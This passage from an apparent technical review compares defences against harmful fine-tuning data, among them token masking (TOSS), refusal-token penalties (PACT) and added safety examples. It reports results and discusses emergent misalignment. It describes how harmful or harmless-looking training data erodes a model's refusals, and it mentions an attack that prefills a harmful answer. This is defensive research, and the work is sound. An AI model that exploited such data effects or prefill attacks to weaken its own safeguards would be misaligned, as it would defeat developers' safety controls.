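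The paper also proves that fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful answers by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ plus the guardrail's worst miss rate, where $\varepsilon$ is the average KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers. But Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives the tighter limit $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ for any two models, so the theorem is not evidence that the guardrail's scores help.

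### Masking the tokens that a harmful model predicts

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* first tried a simpler method, masking the loss on the first five tokens of every answer. This made the fine-tuned model safer but worse at the task, because those tokens often contain part of what the customer wants it to learn. Some later tokens also moved the model towards harmful behaviour.

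The paper's method, TOSS, instead trains two reference models from the original chat model, one on harmful requests with harmful answers and one on good examples of the task. The score of a token in the customer's data is the difference between their losses:

$$S_t = \ell_t^{\text{task}} - \ell_t^{\text{harm}} = \log\frac{p_t^{\text{harm}}}{p_t^{\text{task}}} .$$

This score has the same form as excess loss, but a high score now makes a token less desirable for training. Suppose an answer about breaking into a house begins "First, watch the owner". If the harmful model gives "watch" a probability of 0.20 and the task model gives it 0.01, its score is 3.00. If they give "the" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, its score is 0.09. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and masks the 10% with the highest scores.

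Masking 10% of the tokens in each example made the model much less safe. As with Token Cleaning, only a ranking over the whole dataset can mask nearly all the tokens in a harmful answer and none in a good one.

In the main test, the customer's data combined 90,000 ordinary examples from the SlimOrca dataset with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data in the usual way. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the answers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained with each method, so 50 means no difference.

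| Method | HEx-PHI | Anthropic harmlessness test | SlimOrca task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking random tokens | 65.0 | 52.5 | 48.0 |
| Adding safety examples | 64.6 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| SEAL, which drops whole examples | 68.8 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| TOSS | 87.5 | 88.8 | 68.4 |

TOSS did much better than the other methods, but masking random tokens scored 65.0 on HEx-PHI, only 3.8 points below SEAL. SEAL also dropped only 10% of the examples, though about 20% were harmful, so at least half of the harmful examples stayed in the training data. TOSS kept its lead when the researchers dropped other shares of the data.

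A model can win most comparisons and still give many harmful answers, because GPT-4o can choose the less harmful of two harmful answers. In a further experiment, the harmful reference model had seen no examples about privacy, although the customer's data contained harmful ones. The model trained with TOSS won 90.8% of comparisons on HEx-PHI, but 53% of its answers were still harmful, compared with 88% after ordinary fine-tuning.

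When the customer's data contained only harmless examples, TOSS scored 55.8 on HEx-PHI and SEAL scored 55.6. TOSS still did better on the task, scoring 60.6 against SEAL's 52.4. TOSS therefore seems much better at blocking harmful examples than at preventing the damage from harmless ones.

TOSS also needs a well-trained harmful reference model. On Llama 2, it won 69% of comparisons on HEx-PHI when that model was trained on 1,300 harmful examples, but only 44% with 500. An extended version, TOSS-Pro, finds the highest-scoring tokens in the customer's data, adds the examples containing them to the harmful training set and retrains the harmful model. After two rounds, the win rate was about 74% whether the harmful set started with 500 or 1,300 examples.

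### Holding the words of a refusal steady

A developer can also leave the customer's data alone and protect the words the model uses to refuse. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, find these words by having a chat model answer harmful requests safely. At each position of its answers, they compare the probability that the chat model gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary with the probability from its base model:

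$$d(v) = \text{average of}\;\left[p^{\text{chat}}(v)-p^{\text{base}}(v)\right].$$

The 50 tokens with the highest averages are the safety tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top ten include "I", "'m", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or" and a comma.

Raising the logits of these tokens in the base model reduced harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the logits of random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the safety tokens raised harmful answers only to 41.5%. The first result may be partly an artefact, because a model that constantly favours "I" and "cannot" might write broken text, which a judge would count as safe.

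During fine-tuning, their method, PACT, keeps the ordinary loss on all tokens and adds a penalty for changing the predictions of the safety tokens $S$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_t\sum_{v\in S} r_t(v)\log\frac{r_t(v)}{q_t(v)}, \qquad r_t(v) = \frac{d(v)\,p_t^{\text{ref}}(v)}{\sum_{u\in S}d(u)\,p_t^{\text{ref}}(u)} .$$

Here $T$ is the number of positions, $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the chat model, and $q_t$ is the trained model's prediction restricted to the safety tokens. Because $d(v)$ weights only the reference probabilities, the penalty isn't zero even for an unchanged model. Suppose the reference model gives "I" 60% and "can" 40% of the probability within the set, with $d$ values of 0.3 and 0.1. The target for "I" is then 82%, so training strengthens the most typical refusal words slightly beyond their original level. If the code rescales $q_t$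 to add up to one, as the description suggests, the penalty constrains only the relative probabilities of the safety tokens, not their total probability.

If the training example is harmful, the harmful answer in the frozen copy's input makes the copy less likely to refuse as well. PACT therefore mixes the copy's prediction with one it makes without the request in its input. The table gives the Qwen model's task accuracy, then its percentage of harmful answers on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. A tenth of the 5,000 training examples were harmful.

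| Method | GSM8K | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6 / 7.0 | 87.2 / 7.0 | 83.2 / 7.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7 / 94.5 | 95.9 / 95.0 | 89.9 / 95.0 |
| Limit on the first tokens | 56.0 / 80.0 | 92.3 / 45.5 | 89.3 / 45.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 / 29.5 | 92.8 / 20.5 | 89.1 / 13.5 |

This model gave far fewer harmful answers with PACT than with Qi and colleagues' limit, which also prevented it from learning any mathematics. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the limit did not hurt mathematics at all. PACT lowered accuracy most on film reviews, to 3.1 points below ordinary fine-tuning. When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning hardly weakened the refusals, but PACT still lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%.

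Most of the protection came from a better reference prediction, and only a small part came from limiting the penalty to a few tokens. On the news task, 73.0% of answers were harmful with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, and 69.0% were harmful with a penalty on only the safety tokens. Weighting those tokens by $d(v)$ lowered the figure to 51.5%, and adding the prediction made without the request lowered it further to 10.5%.

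### Adding safety data

Mixing safety examples into the training data doesn't require scoring tokens. Ten examples repaired Guo and colleagues' model, which suggests that a few can be enough after harmless fine-tuning. A few help less when the training data contains thousands of harmful examples. In the TOSS comparison, which had that many, adding a few safety examples worked no better than masking random tokens.

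The form of the examples matters too. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a refusal follows the first part of a harmful answer, and masked the loss on the harmful part. When an attacker supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued it in 4.5% of cases, compared with 57.0% before this training. The model also resisted later fine-tuning somewhat better, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its refusals.

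Developers can train a model on complete refusals while also keeping the first words of its answers stable. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code generation, combines the two and argues that they serve different purposes.

### When no single token is harmful

The methods differ in what a developer must have before fine-tuning starts.

| Approach | What the developer needs | What it is likely to miss |
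|---|---|---|
| Masking harmful targets (TOSS) | Examples of the harm and of the task | Harm unlike the examples |
| Limiting the first tokens | The original model | Harm that begins later in an answer |
| Protecting safety tokens (PACT) | The original model, its base model and harmful requests | Harmful answers to requests that the model should not refuse |
| Weighting by a guardrail (STAR-DSS) | The original model and a guardrail | Harm that the guardrail does not recognise |
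| Adding safety data | Harmful requests with good answers | Situations unlike those requests |

All of these methods have trouble when the harm lies in the meaning of a whole response. Suppose a customer's data includes a question about pensions with the answer "Put all of it into one company's shares". Every word is ordinary, so TOSS would find the problem only if its harmful model had learned from similar advice. Even then, it might mask "all" and "one" and train on the rest. Keeping refusals stable doesn't help, because the model should answer the question, and extra examples of refusing to help with crimes don't teach it to give better financial advice.

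Sometimes the harm is an omission. For example, every line of a program can be normal even though the program puts a user's input into a database query without checking it. Masking can't target the missing check because it has no tokens, and therefore no token loss.

Narrow data of this kind can also cause emergent misalignment, the spread of misbehaviour to unrelated subjects. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several ways to prevent it. Keeping all predictions close to the original model's was effective, but it hindered learning when the task required a large change. Mixing in carefully selected safety data worked best overall, but the model could still learn the harmful behaviour within the narrow subject.

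Scoring whole examples avoids the need to find harmful tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, calculate how a training example would change the model's parameters and compare that change with the directions parameters move during training on harmful answers and during safety training. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 harmless examples, its parameters drifted steadily in the harmful direction and its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. A high-risk example may therefore contain nothing a reader would recognise as harmful. However, a single score per example can't show which part of it to keep.
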